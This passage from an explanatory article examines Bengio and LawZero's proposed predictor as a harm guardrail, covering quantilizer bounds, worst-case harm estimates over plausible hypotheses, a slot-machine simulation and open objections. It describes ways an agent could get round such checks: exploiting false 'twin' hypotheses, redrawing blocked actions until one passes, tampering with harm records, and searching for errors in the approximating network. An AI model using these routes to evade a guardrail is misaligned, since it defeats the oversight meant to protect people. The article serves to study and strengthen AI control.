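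The theorem covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, uncoordinated honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors. They also leave open whether the data can reveal the relevant hazards. If nothing in the data suggests that a drug has a certain side effect, even the exact posterior will not predict it.

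Taylor's bound is stronger in this respect, because it also covers harms that nobody thought to specify. The guardrail covers only harms that fall under H and that the predictor can forecast from the data.

### Asking what a careful person would do

To build a base distribution, a developer could ask how likely a careful nurse is to take each possible action. In factual syntax, this question is about what the nurse does rather than what a document says. The predictor can also represent an engineer's test of a valve and the report of that test as separate events, which a text model has no particular reason to do. This would repair a major weakness of the "good person" prompt if the predictor has learned the distinction.

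However, it would not remove the twins, because the predictor's answer is still a Bayesian average over hypotheses about nurses. An agent that selects strongly or repeatedly from these estimates could exploit the twins just as it would with an ideal imitator.

Access to the predictor may also be restricted. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave, since users could ask what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. A quantilizer that used the predictor as its base would need permission to ask about agents' behaviour.

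In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio suggested turning the predictor into an agent more directly, by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio expected similar guarantees to hold, but the July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work. If the agent took the action rated most likely to achieve both goals, it would tend to choose actions whose safety the predictor overestimates. Taylor's bound would also no longer apply, since nothing would keep the agent close to human behaviour.

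### Why doubt is useful in a harm estimate

A more modest approach is to let another model propose actions and use the predictor to check them. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate code then compares those estimates with preset limits.

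A false hypothesis with a small weight is less dangerous in a harm estimate than in an imitator. A hypothesis with 10% of an imitator's weight made a 0.1-quantilizer choose the disastrous Sunday trade every time. In a harm estimate, a false hypothesis with the same weight might predict that an action sure to cause disaster is harmless. The other 90% of the weight still predicts disaster, so the estimate only falls from 100% to 90%, and the guardrail blocks the action. If the false hypothesis predicts that a safe action is harmful, the system may lose a useful action, but it does no damage.

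An average can still fail if the true hypothesis is in the minority. If a disaster is certain but only hypotheses with 10% of the weight predict it, the average estimate of its probability is 10%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote might miss the danger, but the highest of the members' estimates can't be lower than the correct member's.

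The 2024 paper turns this into a bound. It uses the same top set of plausible hypotheses as the pessimistic imitator, but takes the maximum of their harm estimates where the imitator takes the minimum of their action probabilities:

P(H | true hypothesis) ≤ max P(H | hypothesis in the top set)

This holds as long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set, which again has a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Here α is the top set's parameter, not the guardrail threshold above. The bound covers every action at once, so an agent that searched a billion actions for one that the guardrail underestimates would find none.

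This suggests a way to combine the two methods, inferred here from their bounds. A quantilizer could propose an action and do nothing if the worst plausible estimate of the chance of harm exceeded 0.01%. Assuming that doing nothing is safe, the chance of a harm covered by H would be at most 0.01% per decision, however small q was. Taylor's bound would still limit all other harms to 1/q times the base's. As with the pessimistic imitator's requests for help, the system must not respond to a blocked action by drawing new ones until one passes.

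Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which keeping a twin helps. One hypothesis defines H as harm that occurs, and another as harm that someone records. They make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so accurate data can't separate them. A plan to stop recording allergic reactions looks excellent under the second hypothesis. A guardrail that keeps both hypotheses uses the higher estimate of harm, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if the designers' idea of harm includes tampering.

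### The price of caution

The maximum can be far too high, because some simple hypothesis that fits all the data may predict harm from almost anything. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem and tests it in a small simulation. An agent chooses among ten slot machines, each with ten yes-or-no features. A machine's average reward is the number of its features that belong to a hidden pattern, and there are 1,024 possible patterns. The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of the best machine, so the machines with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. Each game lasts up to 25 turns.

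Over 10,000 games per setting, the results depended heavily on the size of the top set:

| Guardrail | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum over a large set (α near 0) | Rejected almost every action; few explosions and little reward |
| Maximum over a small set (α near 1) | Rejected few actions; frequent explosions |
| Maximum with a middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
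| Average over all hypotheses | No explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at loose limits |

With 1,024 equally likely patterns, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore probably applies only where the guardrail is nearly useless. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

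Even a guardrail given the true pattern allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions at that risk would cause an explosion in 93% of games. A limit on each action has to be much lower than the risk designers will accept for the whole task.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that nobody has published a method for contextualization, and the 2026 paper only lists the requirements for one. A real system would have to process an enormous number of documents and decide which statements are measurements, who made each claim and whether a quotation is sincere. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can treat statements as communication acts by default and withhold answers when the data are doubtful. That limits the damage from a mislabelled claim, but it leaves the system fewer direct facts to learn from.

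It is unclear whether the predictor will interpret factual syntax as its designers intend. Outside science, it will rarely see whether a claim was true, so it might learn that "X is true" means "well-informed people would say X", which gives the same answers except when well-informed people are wrong. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because one fact can explain many sources, measurements and consequences at once, while a substitute meaning would fit some of them badly. They regard this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations.

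This relates to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned rather than what people would say. According to a summary of the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio holds that the predictor may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety without fully solving the problem. The 2026 paper is more cautious. It acknowledges that a network could contain knowledge, or even a hidden optimizer, that never appears in its explanations, and relies on the theorem's assumptions to make a dangerous optimizer unlikely.

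Even without a hidden optimizer, an agent that proposes actions might defeat a harm estimate by learning to find errors in a neural network that only approximates the posterior. The bound over plausible hypotheses doesn't cover such errors, and Bengio and colleagues list them as an open problem. A quantilizer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its base proposes a harmful plan 0.1% of the time and the guardrail misses 1% of those plans, one proposal in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. With q = 0.01, selection can raise that to one in 1,000, the rate at which the base proposes harmful plans without a guardrail.

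### Tests and plans in 2026

LawZero has proposed experiments but doesn't appear to have published a test of the predictor. In late November 2026, its research page listed two conceptual papers and a study of whether language models notice changes to their internal activations. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect and locate these changes, often with perfect accuracy, but this doesn't provide evidence of how well contextualization or the guardrail would work. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the system as work in progress, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

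According to the 2026 paper, the predictor should not start from a pretrained text model, though experiments that do could still provide useful evidence. Training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by the time of the Wiblin interview. Critics, according to the episode summary, doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice or arrive in time to matter.

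LawZero's first product is likely to be much less ambitious. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. The text model would still generate the actions, and the new predictor would be used only to block some of them.
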